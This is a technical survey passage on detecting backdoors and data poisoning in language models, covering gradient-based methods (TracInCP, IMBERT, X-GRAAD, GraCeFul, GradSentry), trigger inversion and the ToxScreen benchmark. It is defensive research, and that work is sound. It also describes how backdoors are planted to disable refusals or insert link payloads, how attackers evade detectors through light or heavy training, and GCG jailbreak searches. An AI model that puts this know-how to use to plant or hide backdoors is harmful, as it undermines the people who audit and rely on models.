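Gradients become more useful when a defender compares their directions. Influence estimation tries to find which training examples caused a particular prediction. One method, TracInCP, saves copies of the model at several points during training. At each of these checkpoints $t$, it computes the gradient $g_i$ of training example $i$ and the gradient $g_{\text{test}}$ of the prediction under investigation. Leaving out a constant, the influence score is

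$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\left(g_i^{(t)}\cdot g_{\text{test}}^{(t)}\right),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The dot product is large when training on example $i$ would have made the test prediction much more likely. It equals the two norms multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

Gradient size can distort a ranking based on dot products. Suppose the model has learned a poisoned example so well that its gradient norm is only 0.01, but its gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with that of a triggered test input. An unrelated clean example with a high loss has a gradient norm of 5 and a cosine of 0.1. If the test gradient has a norm of 1, the poisoned example scores 0.009 and the clean one 0.5, so the clean example ranks far above the one that helped create the backdoor.

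Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it with a deliberately easy problem. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 pictures of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". The classifiers then labelled every new zero an aeroplane. Classifiers trained without the added pictures labelled zeros almost at random, so those pictures were clearly responsible. But none of the four influence methods consistently ranked any of them among the five most influential training examples. During training, the median loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude below the median loss on the photographs, and the ratio of their gradient norms closely followed the ratio of their losses.

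The timing of the measurement also mattered. Within the third epoch alone, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. A related method, TracIn, scores each example only around the step at which the model trains on it, so two equally important zeros could get very different scores because the model trained on them at different steps. TracInCP avoids this by scoring every example at every checkpoint. It did better than TracIn, but still poorly.

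The remedy is to divide each gradient by its norm before taking the dot product:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\frac{g_i^{(t)}\cdot g_{\text{test}}^{(t)}}{\|g_i^{(t)}\|\,\|g_{\text{test}}^{(t)}\|}.$$

In the numerical example, the poisoned example now scores 0.9 and the clean one 0.1. With this change, the five highest-ranked images were consistently zeros for all four influence methods. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, improved by up to 25 times.

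A single gradient norm for the whole model can still be a problem because a few layers may dominate it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that in one of their image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient norm. They therefore also tested a version that normalises each layer separately.

#### Results on text

They tested both versions on the concealed attack by Wallace and colleagues, with 50 poisoned examples hidden among 67,349 film-review sentences and phrases. The model was RoBERTa, with 125 million weights. Given a test input that the attack had affected, both versions ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly, while the methods without normalisation did poorly. The perplexity ranking described earlier had caught only 36% of the poisoned examples from the same kind of attack.

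The comparison favors the gradient method because it started from an affected input, and the perplexity filter didn't. To find affected inputs, Hammoudeh and Lowd examine many inputs and look for any with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. They then discard those examples and retrain, repeating until the suspicious prediction changes. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but at least one of the inputs must contain it.

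An example of the unwanted behaviour can also serve as the reference. Reddy and colleagues studied models that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 similar but secure pieces of code by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. These models had no trigger, and the method needed examples of the harmful answers, so someone would have to notice the behaviour before tracing it this way.

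### Gradients with respect to the input

A defender can also measure how the loss changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding shows how sensitive the prediction is to that token. The norm of this gradient gives each token a score, which can help locate a trigger in a suspicious input.

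*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses each token's gradient norm to protect BERT classifiers that already contain a backdoor. The correct label of a new input is unknown, so the method computes the loss as though the model's prediction were correct. It then deletes the tokens with the largest gradient norms and classifies the remaining text.

The largest gradients usually belonged to the trigger. In each input containing a trigger, He and colleagues selected the tokens with the largest gradients, taking as many as the trigger contained. Depending on the dataset, 94% to 98.5% of the selected tokens belonged to the trigger when it consisted of rare words, compared with 60% to 76% when it was a fixed sentence.

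A simple argument suggests why longer triggers are harder to locate. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, consider a trigger that changes $m$ parts of the input, each by an amount $\alpha$, and changes the loss by $\delta L$. To a first approximation, the average gradient over those parts must be

$$\frac{\delta L}{\alpha m}.$$

Each word in a trigger sentence can contribute part of the change in the prediction, so it may stand out less than a single trigger word, which has to produce the whole change.

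#### Small gradients and large ones

Deleting the tokens with the largest gradients from every input can also remove words the classifier needs. In the review "a sometimes tedious film", the word with the largest gradient is "tedious", and the classifier can't recognise the opinion without it. When IMBERT deleted three tokens from every SST-2 input, the success rate of attacks using rare words fell from 100% to 36.7%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell by 16.6 percentage points.

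He and colleagues found that triggered inputs usually had small gradient norms concentrated in a narrow range, while those of most clean inputs ranged from 0 to 7. They therefore changed the method to delete one of the top three tokens only if its gradient norm was below 1. The small gradients fit the output-layer formula, because the backdoored model is very confident on triggered inputs, so its loss and error vector are close to zero.

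IMBERT looks for tokens whose gradients are large compared with the rest of the input but small in absolute terms. The comparison of clean and triggered inputs is the closest thing to a direct test of gradient size in a language model, and it suggests that small gradients are the sign of poison. But it covers input gradients in a classifier that has already learned the backdoor, not weight gradients for examples in a training set.

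With the threshold, accuracy on SST-2 now fell by only one point, but attack success with rare words rose back to 60.4%. This suggests that in about a quarter of the attacks, the threshold kept a trigger token that the original method would have deleted. Small gradients were common among triggered inputs but far from universal.

IMBERT did better against the fixed-sentence trigger, cutting attack success to 18.9% on SST-2, compared with 99.8% for ONION, and to 2.6% on AG News. It barely helped against a sentence-pattern trigger on SST-2, where 94.1% of attacks still succeeded. He and colleagues partly blame the attack's automatic paraphrases, which often changed the meaning of the text. Even a clean classifier was 11.5 points less accurate on the paraphrased SST-2 inputs, so some apparent attack successes were probably ordinary classification errors.

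#### A small test on GPT-2

Granziol and Flynn studied the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which is how quickly the input gradient changes. In a simple image classifier, poisoning increased this curvature much more than it increased the curvature with respect to the weights. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer forbidden questions only when the prompt contained a password, and ranked the vocabulary by each token's weight in the direction of greatest curvature.

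The five pieces of the password ranked between 30,311th and 48,693rd in the clean model and between 57th and 97th in the poisoned one. Even after this rise, the highest-ranked token, a hyphen, had about forty times the weight of any piece of the password. A defender who didn't know the password would have to pick it out from nearly a hundred tokens. The password was also easier to detect in this test because half of the fine-tuning examples contained it.

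### Combining gradients with attention

*Unmasking Backdoors*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses attention as well as gradients. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token in a model draws on every other token. The paper's method, X-GRAAD, assumes that a trigger attracts an unusual amount of attention and has a large input gradient.

For each token, it calculates two numbers:

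- The attention score is the total attention the token receives, averaged over all layers and attention heads, minus the average for the sentence.
- The gradient score is the norm of the token's input gradient divided by the average norm in the sentence.

A token's score is the attention it receives minus the average, multiplied by the ratio of its gradient norm to the average norm. The highest token score is the sentence's anomaly score. Each token distributes a total attention of 1, so the average received is also 1. A trigger that receives an attention of 4 and has five times the average gradient norm therefore scores $(4-1)\times 5=15$, while an ordinary word with an attention of 1.5 and 1.5 times the average norm scores $(1.5-1)\times 1.5=0.75$.

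X-GRAAD also keeps the low loss of a confident prediction from automatically shrinking the gradient, because it differentiates the predicted class's score before the softmax instead of the loss. It then divides by the sentence average, which removes the gradient's overall size, used by IMBERT as a warning sign when small, and keeps only the differences between tokens.

When a sentence's anomaly score exceeds a threshold, the method inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens, then classifies the altered sentence. The researchers tested this on BERT and two smaller relatives, DistilBERT and ALBERT. They used three attacks with rare words as triggers: BadNets, the standard version; RIPPLES, which strengthens the backdoor during training; and LWS, which learns word substitutions. The table gives the remaining attack success rates, averaged over five runs.

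| Model | Attack | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | BadNets | 2.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| | RIPPLES | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| | LWS | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ALBERT | BadNets | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | RIPPLES | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| | LWS | 20.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the same settings, ONION left attack success rates of 3% to 21%. Clean accuracy with X-GRAAD was usually within three points of ONION's. The main exceptions were two ALBERT models, including the worst case, LWS on SST-2, where X-GRAAD's accuracy was 81.5% and ONION's was 92.4%. ONION also stopped more attacks in that case.

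In tests on AG News with BadNets and RIPPLES, combining attention and gradient scores reduced attack success more than using either alone. The tests don't establish how useful gradient size would be against other kinds of trigger, because every attack used short, rare words. Changing one character destroys a word trigger such as "cf", but it wouldn't remove a style trigger such as the Biblical style of a question.

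Setting the thresholds also requires clean data. The researchers held out 20% of each original training set and placed each threshold at the 95th percentile of clean anomaly scores for BERT and DistilBERT, but at the 65th for ALBERT. The method therefore alters about 5% of clean inputs for the first two models and 35% for ALBERT. For ALBERT, the difficult case, lowering the threshold further reduced attack success and, surprisingly, increased clean accuracy. The paper suggests that altering triggered inputs pushes their predictions towards the correct class, but this can't explain a gain in accuracy on clean inputs.

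Extending the method to text generators would require choosing which probability to differentiate, because a generator produces many tokens rather than one predicted class. Differentiating the probability of the whole answer would mix the begonia sentence with all the advice before it. Differentiating each token's probability separately would avoid this, but a 500-token answer would need 500 backward passes.

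## Does the shape of a gradient separate poison better than its size?

The output-layer gradient of Llama-2-7B is a matrix with about 131 million entries, which the gradient norm reduces to one number. Two filters for language models use the pattern in the matrix instead. GraCeFul groups examples whose gradients point in similar directions, and GradSentry measures how evenly each gradient's strength is spread over independent directions.

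Both filters caught nearly all the poison in most tests on short-answer questions. But the payload in those tests made the poisoned answers roughly three times as long as the clean ones, and a longer answer can spread out a gradient even without a backdoor.

### GraCeFul: grouping similar gradients

Wu and colleagues designed GraCeFul for a developer who is about to fine-tune a trusted model on untrusted data. It has five steps:

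1. Run each example through the model separately and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the output layer.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the rows and columns to rapid ones.
3. Keep only the slowest eighth of the patterns in each direction, which leaves 1/64 of the numbers, or about two million.
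4. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across the dataset.
5. Split the examples into two clusters by the cosine similarity of their 32 numbers, and discard the smaller cluster.

The output-layer formula suggests why this can work. A gradient is a sum of contributions from the answer's tokens, so if every poisoned answer contains the begonia sentence, that sentence's tokens add a similar matrix to every poisoned gradient. The clean answers have less in common.

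It is less clear what the cosine transform contributes. Wu and colleagues chose it because earlier work found that models learn backdoors faster at low frequencies. That work concerned how a model's output varies with its input, but step 2 measures variation across the rows of a weight matrix, which follow the order of tokens in the vocabulary. In its standard form, the transform also preserves every distance and angle between gradients, so it can't separate the poison by itself. Any benefit must come from what step 3 discards. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms but didn't test the method without the transform.

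In tests on Llama-2-7B with three kinds of inserted trigger and a poison rate of 10%, GraCeFul flagged at least 98% of the poisoned examples in FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, and between 87% and 89% in WebQA, with almost no false alarms. Attack success fell to 0% for all twelve combinations of trigger and dataset. This is surprising for WebQA, because the filter left about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples in the training data.

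Gradients from the model's last attention layer worked as well as those from the output layer, but 60% to 99% of attacks still succeeded when the gradients came from the first attention layer.

#### A harder test

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, which proposes a competing detection method, reports much less consistent results for GraCeFul. It tested GraCeFul on CoQA and on samples of 10,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs from two translation datasets.

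| Trigger | Trigger–payload pairs | Recall, IWSLT translation | Recall, WMT translation | Recall, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 3 | 49.3% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Combination of words | 3 | 34.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Sentence pattern | 1 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 100% |

The paper attributes GraCeFul's poor result to its assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise. The assumption is a plausible cause because three payloads can form three groups, but GraCeFul makes only two clusters, so some poison may end up with the clean examples. With one payload, recall was at least 97.6% on all three datasets.

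GraCeFul also flagged 17% to 21% of the clean CoQA examples in this test, although Wu and colleagues had found almost no false alarms on the same dataset. The poison rates were lower here, at 1% to 5%. When the poisoned group is very small, GraCeFul may split the data between two kinds of clean answer instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones.

#### Gradient directions in image classifiers

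In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use gradient directions to find poisoned images. They train a classifier on the suspect data. For each image, they compute the gradient of the labelled class's score with respect to the classifier's internal activations, not its weights. They then measure the angle between this gradient and that of a clean reference image from the same class.

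The gradients in an ordinary class point in similar directions, but those in the attacker's chosen class are much more dispersed because the classifier reaches the same label from two very different kinds of image. The method finds the dispersed class, then removes the images whose gradients lie furthest from the clean reference. Yuan and colleagues gave the detectors ten clean images per class, although their method needs only one. The method would need changes to work on a text generator, which has no fixed set of classes to compare.

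### GradSentry: measuring how far a gradient is spread

GradSentry, the filter Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, scores each example without comparing it with others. It starts with the same output-layer gradient and keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns. It then uses a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns at right angles to one another, each with a strength called its singular value.

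The filter takes the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$. The score is the normalised spectral entropy of these shares:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad k=16.$$

It is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.

A smaller example has $k=4$ and singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The entropy is 0.79, and dividing by $\log 4\approx 1.39$ gives a score of about 0.57. Four equal singular values would give a score of 1. Multiplying the gradient by 100 would multiply every singular value by 100 and leave the shares unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

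The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of directions, meaning the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. In the example, this is $e^{0.79}\approx 2.2$. With $k=16$, a score of 0.75 corresponds to $16^{0.75}=8$ directions.

GradSentry discards examples that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, it draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores, finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and picks the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

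Zhao and colleagues say poisoned examples score high because training on one must both preserve the model's normal behaviour and link the trigger to the payload, which spreads the gradient over more directions. A clean example mostly reinforces directions already established in the model.

### How well GradSentry works

The main tests used the same sixteen combinations of dataset and trigger as the comparison in which most attacks still worked after ONION, again with Llama-2-7B and a poison rate of 10%. The table gives the range over the four triggers. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. The last two columns come from a separate test on data with no poison.

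| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | Clean data kept, GradSentry | Clean data kept, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 69.7–73.4% | 88.5–89.7% | 93.9–94.6% | 89.36% | 52.46% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.94% | 95.70% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 99.94% | 77.64% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 99.42% | 91.66% |

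GradSentry caught every poisoned example and reduced attack success to 0% in all sixteen settings. Its weakness was on WebQA, where its F1 scores imply a precision of 54% to 58%, so nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean. Accuracy there stayed close to the undefended model's, so losing these examples did little harm.

The higher recall made almost no difference to attack success. GraCeFul missed more than a tenth of the WebQA poison, but attack success was still 0%. Attack success was above 0% in only one setting, on FreebaseQA, where it was 0.3% even though GraCeFul had missed none of the poison.

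GradSentry's advantage is clearer when there is no poison. GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters, even when nothing is poisoned. On clean WebQA data, it discarded almost half of the dataset, while GradSentry discarded about a tenth.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall was 100% at every rate. Its average F1 was 82.4% at rates of up to 5% and 98.8% at rates above 50%. Some of this rise would happen even if the detector were no better at higher rates, because precision increases with the poison rate. GraCeFul's average F1 was 50% or less once most of the data was poisoned. It labels the smaller cluster as poison, and by then that cluster is likely to be the clean one.

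GradSentry also separated the two groups on FreebaseQA with six other models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral. The best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across models, so a defender can't simply reuse one model's threshold for another.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B instead of a small added set, recall and F1 were identical to two decimal places. This adds little confirmation, because the results had to match if the filter scores the data before fine-tuning begins.

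The researchers also tested poison they had designed to get past their own filter. The filter's recall remained 100% on all four datasets. They claim robustness only against the method they tried and note that a stronger attack might do better.

### Does the score detect backdoors or long answers?

The formula for the output-layer gradient suggests a simpler explanation for these results. Each answer token contributes one outer product, which adds at most one independent direction. An answer of $T$ tokens therefore has at most $T$ singular values above zero, and its score cannot exceed

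$$\frac{\log T}{\log 16}$$

when $T$ is 16 or less. Keeping only some of the rows and columns can't add directions, so the limit still applies after that step.

| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

Wu and colleagues report that answers in each of the four datasets average about five tokens. A clean answer of that length can't score above 0.58. Zhao and colleagues report that the best thresholds in their tests of full fine-tuning were about 0.75 to 0.76 on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ. A clean answer of seven tokens or fewer can't reach those thresholds.

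In all the attacks, the payload was the same invitation to click a link, about a dozen tokens long, added to the end of the correct answer. A typical poisoned answer therefore has about 17 tokens, which allows a score of up to 1. If every token contributed equally and in its own direction, the clean answer would score 0.58 and the poisoned one 1.00, even if the added tokens were harmless.

This inference comes from the formula, not an experiment, and assumes that the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning. If the loss also covered the question, even clean examples would have dozens of tokens, and the limit would have no effect. The limit also doesn't guarantee that long answers score highly, because their tokens' gradients could all point in similar directions.

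Several published results fit this explanation. The type of trigger barely matters. On each of FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, F1 varies by no more than 0.3 percentage points between triggers as different as a rare word and a whole question in Biblical style. The added ending is the same for every trigger. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to this payload and say that changes to the question can't hide it.

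Length may also explain the false alarms on WebQA. Wu and colleagues' training prompt for this dataset is to list all relevant answers, separated by semicolons. A complete answer to the WebQA question "what country borders slovakia?" names five countries, and such a list could easily be long enough to pass the threshold. FreebaseQA has the same prompt but produces almost no false alarms, perhaps because its trivia questions usually have only one answer.

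#### Evidence from different layers

Zhao and colleagues also computed the score from other parts of Llama-2-7B. They say the output layer works best because a backdoor changes the model's output. The length explanation implies something more specific, that the score should work well wherever only the answer tokens can add directions to the gradient.

In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the model uses. In the last layer, the query weights affect a prediction only at the position where the model makes it, so their gradient comes only from positions that predict answer tokens. The same is true of the weights that combine the attention results, and of the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately. The last layer's key and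 value weights also affect the answer through the question, because the model uses the question tokens' keys and values to predict the answer. In earlier layers, all the weights can affect the answer through the question.

The table compares this prediction with the published results. An F1 of about 18% means that the filter flagged almost everything.

| Weights | Can question tokens add directions? | F1, automatic threshold | F1, best threshold |
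|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | No | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Last layer: query and attention output | No | 98.9% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Last layer: feed-forward | No | 99.2–99.5% | 99.6–99.9% |
| Last layer: value | Yes | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Last layer: key | Yes | 19.4% | 83.7% |
| Middle layer: feed-forward | Yes | 18.2% | 91.5–95.4% |
| Middle layer: attention | Yes | 18.2–19.4% | 33.9–82.7% |
| First layer: all | Yes | 0–22.8% | 18.5–54.3% |

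All the weights in the first three rows give an F1 of about 99% or more, and none of the others do. Closeness to the output doesn't explain why the query weights do so much better than the key weights in the same layer.

The limit doesn't fully explain the results for the value weights and the middle layer's feed-forward weights. With a well-chosen threshold, these weights separate most of the poison even though the question can add many directions. The payload's content may be responsible, or its extra tokens may raise the score there too. But a defender couldn't choose the best threshold without knowing which examples were poisoned.

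#### Tests that would settle it

The most direct control would be to add a different harmless ending, the same length as the payload, to each clean answer. If the scores of these answers rose as much as the poisoned answers' scores, GradSentry would be detecting length. If they stayed low, something about the payload or its link to the trigger must matter.

Researchers could also compare poisoned answers only with clean answers of the same length, or cut each answer to several lengths and score each version. *DeGMatch* (2026), a study of how to select training data for reasoning models, used the second method to separate the effect of length from differences in content. It cut the same reasoning examples to 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and recomputed their gradients. The results suggested that the gradients of different examples have more in common as the examples get longer.

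A filter that discards the longest answers would be a useful baseline. On these four datasets, it might do nearly as well as GradSentry without computing gradients.

GradSentry's perfect recall has been shown only for a long payload attached to a short answer. No published test covers payloads that leave the answer at an ordinary length. In the garden-centre data, advice on slugs might take 100 tokens, and the begonia sentence adds about six. Clean and poisoned answers are then both far longer than the 16-token limit, so it no longer separates them. The same is true of documents used for pretraining, where the loss covers every token. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pretraining needs further study.

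GraCeFul may depend less on answer length because it looks for similar gradients. Its high recall on translation with a single payload supports this, since the clean answers there were whole sentences. But a defender could also find a repeated payload by counting phrases in the text.

### Comparing size and shape on the same data

No published study compares gradient size and shape on the same poisoned text. The closest evidence concerns the quality of clean data. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in the attention layers of several language models. It measured size as the sum of the singular values and shape as the effective number of directions, using all the singular values instead of the top 16.

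They first ranked an instruction dataset by each of four automatic quality measures and took the 200 best and 200 worst examples from each ranking. The better examples always had smaller gradients spread over more directions. For one measure, the gradient of Qwen2.5-7B's attention output weights had an effective number of directions of 165 for the better examples and 12.5 for the worse ones.

In Magpie, a cleaner dataset, the gradients of the most and least difficult examples differed in shape but not in size. In the same weights, the gradient size was 3.3 for both groups, while the effective number of directions was 195 for the difficult examples and 152 for the easy ones.

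This result also raises a concern about GradSentry, which treats a widely spread gradient as a sign of poison. For difficult maths problems with detailed solutions, the effective number of directions in the same weights was 510, far higher than for either Magpie group. A similar filter might discard the most valuable examples in a mixed dataset. The comparison is approximate because the layers differ and Li and colleagues counted more directions. The length of the detailed solutions may also contribute to their results.

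Gradient size also depends on length, but in the opposite direction. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, found that examples with longer answers had smaller gradient norms. Choosing data with unnormalised gradients favoured short answers and produced a worse model. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm fell roughly as $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is slower than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ expected if the tokens' gradients were all at right angles to each other.

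The effect of length on the gradient norm can be large enough to disrupt training. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) used the gradient norm to reward a model's answers. Without a correction for length, the model wrote longer and longer answers, and its accuracy collapsed.

These findings suggest that a filter for small norms might have caught much of the same poison as GradSentry in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and for the same reason, which is that the poisoned answers were longer. Lengthening an answer from 5 tokens to 17 would reduce the norm by about 43% if it declined as $1/\log T$, or 46% if it declined as $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the payload's surprising tokens would offset some of this reduction. To find out whether shape is the better signal, researchers would need to test both measures on poisoned and clean answers of equal length.

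## Can a finished model be checked without knowing the trigger?

Someone who downloads the garden centre's model has the weights but not the training data, so they have no examples to filter. If the model has a backdoor, its perplexity on ordinary text is unlikely to reveal it. They can still search for an input that makes the model misbehave, or check its answers for signs of a payload while people use it.

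### Searching for a trigger with gradients

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected payload and works backwards to an input that produces it. Classifiers are the easiest case, because the payload can only be one of a few labels. To check a film-review classifier for a backdoor that produces "positive", the defender takes $N$ clean reviews with negative labels, attaches the same string $t$ to each, and looks for the string that minimises

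$$L(t)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{positive}\mid x_i\oplus t),$$

where $x_i\oplus t$ is review $i$ with the string attached. The defender then repeats the search for "negative".

Tokens can't change in small steps, so the search works on their embeddings. It computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the embeddings, moves them slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. The resulting embeddings usually lie between those of real tokens. DBS, a method from 2022, therefore treats each position as a weighted mixture of tokens and adjusts the weights until nearly all the weight is on one token. PICCOLO, from the same year, searches for whole words.

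Any classifier probably has some string that makes it misclassify text, so finding one doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. The defender judges the model by how low the loss gets and how many reviews it classifies differently when the string is added.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, first tried both methods on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. Half of the classifiers had backdoors. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, while DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. A third detector, instead of searching for a trigger, computes simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the median and standard deviation, and passes them to a classifier trained on 100 other models, half of them poisoned. It caught 69% of the backdoored models with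 no false alarms.

### Light and heavy training

The competition's models all came from typical training settings, but an attacker can choose other ones. Yan and colleagues therefore trained backdoors into RoBERTa in three ways:

- Default training used a poison rate of 3% and stopped once attack success reached 70%.
- Lighter training used a poison rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate, and stopped at the same point.
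- Heavier training kept the 3% poison rate but used five times the default learning rate and ran for 200 epochs.

The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over a rare-word, a fixed-sentence and a sentence-pattern trigger.

| Task | Detector | Default | Lighter | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
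| | Weight statistics | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| | Weight statistics | 50% | 73% | 33% |

The attacker gave up very little to evade the detectors. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% in every setting, and attack success never fell below 74%. The table shows only recall, and the study gives no false-alarm rates for clean models trained lightly or heavily.

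Heavy training can make the model respond only to the exact trigger. Similar inputs then have no effect, so the loss is almost flat around the trigger and the gradient can't guide the search. But heavy training doesn't always make detection harder. PICCOLO's detection rate for rare-word triggers in film reviews rose from 5% with default training to 93% with heavy training.

Light training causes a different problem. The loss stays fairly high even at the true trigger, so a search could find the trigger without the defender recognising it. Yan and colleagues report a loss of about 5.0 after light training and 0.6 after default training. The first figure is hard to believe as an ordinary average. If at least 74% of triggered inputs get the attacker's label, the others would need an average loss of 17 or more, which corresponds to a probability below one in ten million for that label. The explanation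 may still be right, but the real gap between the two losses is probably smaller.

The weight-statistics detector failed on heavily trained models because their weights had moved far from those of any model in its training set. Adding heavily trained models might fix this. When adapted to Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the detector caught 77% of default backdoors but only 17% of light ones and 7% of heavy ones.

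### From labels to free text

A film-review classifier has two possible payloads, but a text generator has practically unlimited ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that avoids searching them all by guessing only the payload's first token. For example, a defender could let the garden centre's model finish its advice on slugs, then force the next token to be "Long". If training linked the payload's words strongly enough, the model will continue with "live the begonias", even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation that stays the same across many prompts.

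The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) records that BAIT perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in one round of the competition. BAIT produced both false alarms and misses on code generators, and the code-scanning paper attributes these errors to how structured code is. Many clean programs continue the same way after the same first token.

Gradient searches have also become better at finding short triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a method that recovered the triggers "mb" and "Tell me seriously" more reliably than earlier searches. But those tests used tasks with a fixed set of labels, so the defender could still try every label as the payload.

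### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether a defender can recover a trigger from a text generator. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models, with between one billion and 70 billion weights. Most had a poison rate of 10%, and some had 1% or 5%. The backdoors had four aims:

- to stop the model refusing harmful requests;
- to make its answers strongly negative;
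- to make it label harmful prompts as safe;
- to make it disparage one named person.

The triggers included the word "pls", a statement of the year, phrases referring to Joe Biden, and a question written in Gen-Z slang. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples, so they could separate the effects of the poison from those of ordinary fine-tuning.

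The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, trusted clean model or knowledge of the trigger. In a blog post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that knowing the behaviour is essential. A normal model answers in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and this works much like a backdoor. A defender who looked for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find a great many harmless ones.

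#### The gradient search fails

The main gradient search, called GCG, looks for five tokens that make the model start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". It uses the gradient to choose candidate replacement tokens and keeps the ones that work best. A second version also looks for tokens that suppress the model's internal representation of refusal.

Neither version recovered the planted trigger. Both found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A jailbreak and the trigger both make the model comply, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If many jailbreaks exist and only one trigger, a search is far more likely to end at a jailbreak.

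#### Trying tokens one at a time

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger stopped 97% of refusals, more than any other candidate. Matched clean models had no comparable outlier.

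The trigger ranked first among 24,000 candidates, which would almost never happen by chance, so the ranking is informative. But the test was much easier than the real problem, because the researchers put the trigger in the list themselves and inserted each candidate at the same place the trigger had appeared in training. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would contain a given token less than one time in five. Scanning the whole vocabulary with 150 prompts would require about 19 million answers per model and still would not test phrases of several tokens, such as "the year is 2027".

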